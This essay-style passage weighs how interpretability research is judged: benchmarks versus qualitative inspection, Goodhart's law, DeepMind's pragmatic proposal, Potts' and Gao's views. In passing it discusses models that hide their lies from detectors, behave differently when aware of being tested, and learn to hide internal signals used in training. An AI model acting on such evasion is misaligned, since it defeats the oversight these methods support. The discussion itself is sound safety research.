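A vector like the one for fictional scenarios may represent what its label says, and it helped the people who audited Sonnet 4.5 to some extent. Nobody knows yet whether vectors like it will help with the future models that worry people most. People arguing about the pragmatic approach often treat these three questions as one, although a benchmark is much more useful for answering some of them than others.

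A benchmark can show whether a method is useful now if its task is close to one people need done. It can show whether an explanation is true only if someone knows the right answer, as with a planted program, or if the explanation makes a prediction that could fail. An explanation can also have one of these qualities without the other, as with the imaginary concept "schmarmful". Any claim that a line of research will be useful later is a forecast, and tests on today's models can't settle it. The closest thing to evidence would be a record of how often methods that did well on one generation of models still worked on the next.

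### Numbers and the truth of an explanation

The best-known defence of judging interpretability by looking before measuring is Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, which Anthropic published in March 2024. It starts from Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same averages, spread and correlation. On a graph, one is a smooth curve and another is a straight line with a single stray point, but seeing only the summary numbers makes the datasets look alike.

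Olah and Jermyn think that interpretability researchers often make the mistake of defining a number to track some property, then measuring it very carefully, with error bars, without establishing that it tracks the property at all. They give an example from their own work, in which a new sparsity penalty for dictionary learning produced promising summary statistics. They realised that the statistics were misleading only when they later looked at the features.

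Olah and Jermyn also argue that a single number works best when there are only a few hypotheses to choose from. A physicist who wants to decide between two theories of gravity can measure something for which the theories predict different values. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, so no measurement could have identified the right answer from that list. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is still at this stage, since researchers don't agree on whether models have "features".

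Olah and Jermyn think an observation can be trusted without a number if it shows what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise that can't be explained by the instrument or by anything other than the thing being studied. They argue that Robert Hooke's view of cells through a microscope was convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things first, and they say the same of the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1.

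This is a good reply to part of Casper's complaint about cherry-picking. One striking example can prove that something exists, however hard it was to find. But it can't prove that a label is right or show how common the thing is, which is what someone relying on a method needs to know. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue about what the curve-detector weights mean, and they say it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

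The condition that the pattern must not come from anywhere else is also hard to meet. Olah and Jermyn point out that some saliency maps look highly structured mainly because they reproduce the structure of the original image. SAEs have the same problem. Heap and colleagues got sensibly labelled latents from random networks, and someone who looked only at those latents would have had good reason to see a signal of structure.

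A plausible explanation can be wrong even when several standard methods support it. In one well-known demonstration, researchers applied the usual tools of neuroscience to the 6502, a microprocessor whose design is fully understood. For instance, they disabled parts of the chip and plotted what individual parts responded to. The results looked reasonable but did not explain how the chip works.

Most of machine learning has some protection against bad ideas. A bad idea for an image classifier lowers its accuracy, so researchers drop the idea even if they can't say what is wrong with it. Interpretability has no comparable measure of whether a method has made a network's internals understandable. The field has strong reason to want such a measure, but should not assume that the first available score provides it. Tests on networks that contain a known program come closest to providing one.

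Google DeepMind's team has a less ambitious answer, which is to draw from each explanation a prediction that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. The team considers "this latent matters and its examples look like evaluation awareness" worse evidence than "steering with this vector increases blackmail". If a model refuses harmful requests because of a single direction in its activations, for example, removing that direction should make it comply, and the team found that it does.

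But the same success can be strong or weak evidence depending on how someone found the vector. In another project that the team supervised, SAE latents seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent answers about unknown things, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The team admits that there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with saying "I don't know", but this one was interesting because the researchers hadn't been looking for anything related to refusing to answer. A benchmark that recorded only the size of the effect would leave out how the vector was found.

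### When the task drifts from the goal

The standard objection to any target is Goodhart's law. Once people optimise a measure, it tends to stop measuring what they cared about. DeepMind's team itself raises this objection, with the example of a lie detector that picks up only open admissions like "I should lie now".

Suppose a benchmark contains 90 lies of this kind and 10 in which the model hides its intentions:

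| | Open lies caught | Hidden lies caught | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 85 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 85% |
| Detector B | 65 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 73% |

Detector A wins. If later models stop admitting their lies, it will catch nothing, while detector B might still catch most of them.

The team's remedy is for researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, try them on different data, and replace any task that no longer tracks the goal. Critics in 2026 replied that this leaves out the hard part, since the team doesn't say who should check, how often, or how to tell when a task has drifted. They have a point, because in the example someone could report separate scores for open and hidden lies only after thinking of the distinction.

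Still, reconstruction error is also a proxy, and it proved unreliable in SAEBench, so Goodhart's law isn't a reason to go back to it. Researchers could partly guard against Goodhart's law by using several dissimilar tasks and withholding some from the people who develop the methods.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment has a subtler version of the problem. Lindsey's team wanted steering to suppress awareness of testing, so it made sense to optimise for that, but not for more misbehaviour, because the rate of misbehaviour was what they were trying to find out. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. Vectors that did equally well on the part of the task that was safe to optimise therefore gave different results for misbehaviour. The researchers had to explore further to understand why, and a higher score would not have explained the difference.

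Other critics in 2026 worried about what would happen to research if it were judged only by task performance. Studying activations takes extra work, but it has to compete with methods such as prompting that avoid that work. The critics expected projects to survive because they beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how a model works. One of their examples was natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Nobody can trace a sentence in such a description to a particular part of the activation, so success in an audit would not amount to understanding.

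This complaint isn't very persuasive when a researcher offers a tool, because users have every reason to count the extra resources it requires, but it is stronger when a researcher offers an explanation. DeepMind's team partly allows for this. It expects a new method to beat baselines, while an explanation of something relevant to safety only has to make correct and non-trivial predictions. However, the team also thinks that most contributions to safety from today's models will be methods, since insights into a particular model soon go out of date. On that view, few projects would be exempt from having to beat baselines.

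Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, gives a mixed answer on how useful interpretability has been so far. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists cases where it led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's outputs to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. The discovery of circuits that repeat earlier text led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Including less formal analysis of how networks learn, as Potts does, makes his claim easier to support but makes his evidence less relevant to the methods that Casper criticised.

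Potts concedes much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of circuits or activations played no part. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published later that year, comes closer to one, though it exposed a weakness in a test rather than repairing a fault in the model.

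Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop being enough. This sensibly separates the choice of test, which depends on what works today, from the decision to invest, which depends on a guess about the future.

### Research that has no use yet

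A commenter on DeepMind's proposal, identified only as Richard, thought that asking for a plan in advance would steer people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Potts similarly lists fields that people once thought were obscure and irrelevant: theoretical physics, which led to the atomic bomb; number theory, which led to modern encryption; information theory, which led to digital communication; and neural networks, which led to today's AI.

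Such lists show that research with no present use can become enormously useful later. They don't show how often this happens, because people tend to forget the fields that stayed obscure. We would need to know about those failures too to decide how many people should do open-ended research. Another commenter replied to Richard that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from more incremental work. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger.

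DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because many enjoy it most. Like Casper, they recommend changing the balance of research, with some of the field carrying on as before.

Some of the best evidence for exploration comes from the team that DeepMind holds up as an example. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a final result, but not very helpful before then. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, until they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent this character. That gave them their first measurable question, which was whether holding the model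 to a high value along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team agrees that the project might have failed if it had started with a task. It attributes the success to good judgement and to early access to new models, where almost any investigation may find something, and doubts that most researchers have these advantages.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the fullest defence of reverse-engineering, appeared four days after DeepMind's proposal. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can form a wrong picture without noticing, whereas a proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects AGI to be very different from current models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance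 of seeing when it is about to fail.

Gao thinks a field without good feedback is in trouble, but he wants to measure understanding directly. For features, researchers could replace activations with what the explanations predict and see how much performance the model loses. For circuits, they could use causal scrubbing. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone can think of, so they have to work with weaker ones and gradually tighten them. Researchers have little reason to try stricter measures, though, because the results may look no more impressive than older ones.

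As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. That circuit contained more than 1,500 channels, spread across over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. But they did this by training new models to have few connections, whereas Wang and colleagues explained a model that already existed. The new models are also far from the frontier. Gao hopes the approach could lead to a fully understandable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and that studying it would teach researchers how to go further.

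It is hard to see on which current task the understandable GPT-1 would count as progress, and here the two sides disagree. DeepMind's team would ask what the model lets anyone do, while Gao would ask whether researchers understood it by a stricter standard than before. The two sides could therefore rank the same two projects in opposite orders without either misreading the evidence.

One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a model, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if Gao would settle for good but uncertain answers. Another commenter defended the work, arguing that the alternatives may work only up to a point. If developers use a signal from inside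 a model to decide how to train it, they encourage the model to hide whatever produced the signal, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

The same commenter thought research should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind's team also wants results within about ten years, but gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Some of the dispute is therefore about how soon AGI might arrive, which has little to do with interpretability.

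*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) offers a compromise. Researchers would train an AI assistant on a measurable task that it can't do well without learning about another model's internals, such as predicting what will happen when someone changes an activation. In one version, an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts that people could read, and a decoder has to answer questions about the model from that list alone.

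The hope is that with enough data and computing power, the assistant will come to understand the model completely, even if no person does. But someone would still have to check what it tells people, as with natural language autoencoders. If the decoder predicts well from a list of concepts, the list must contain useful information, but the decoder may not use the words the way a human reader would understand them.
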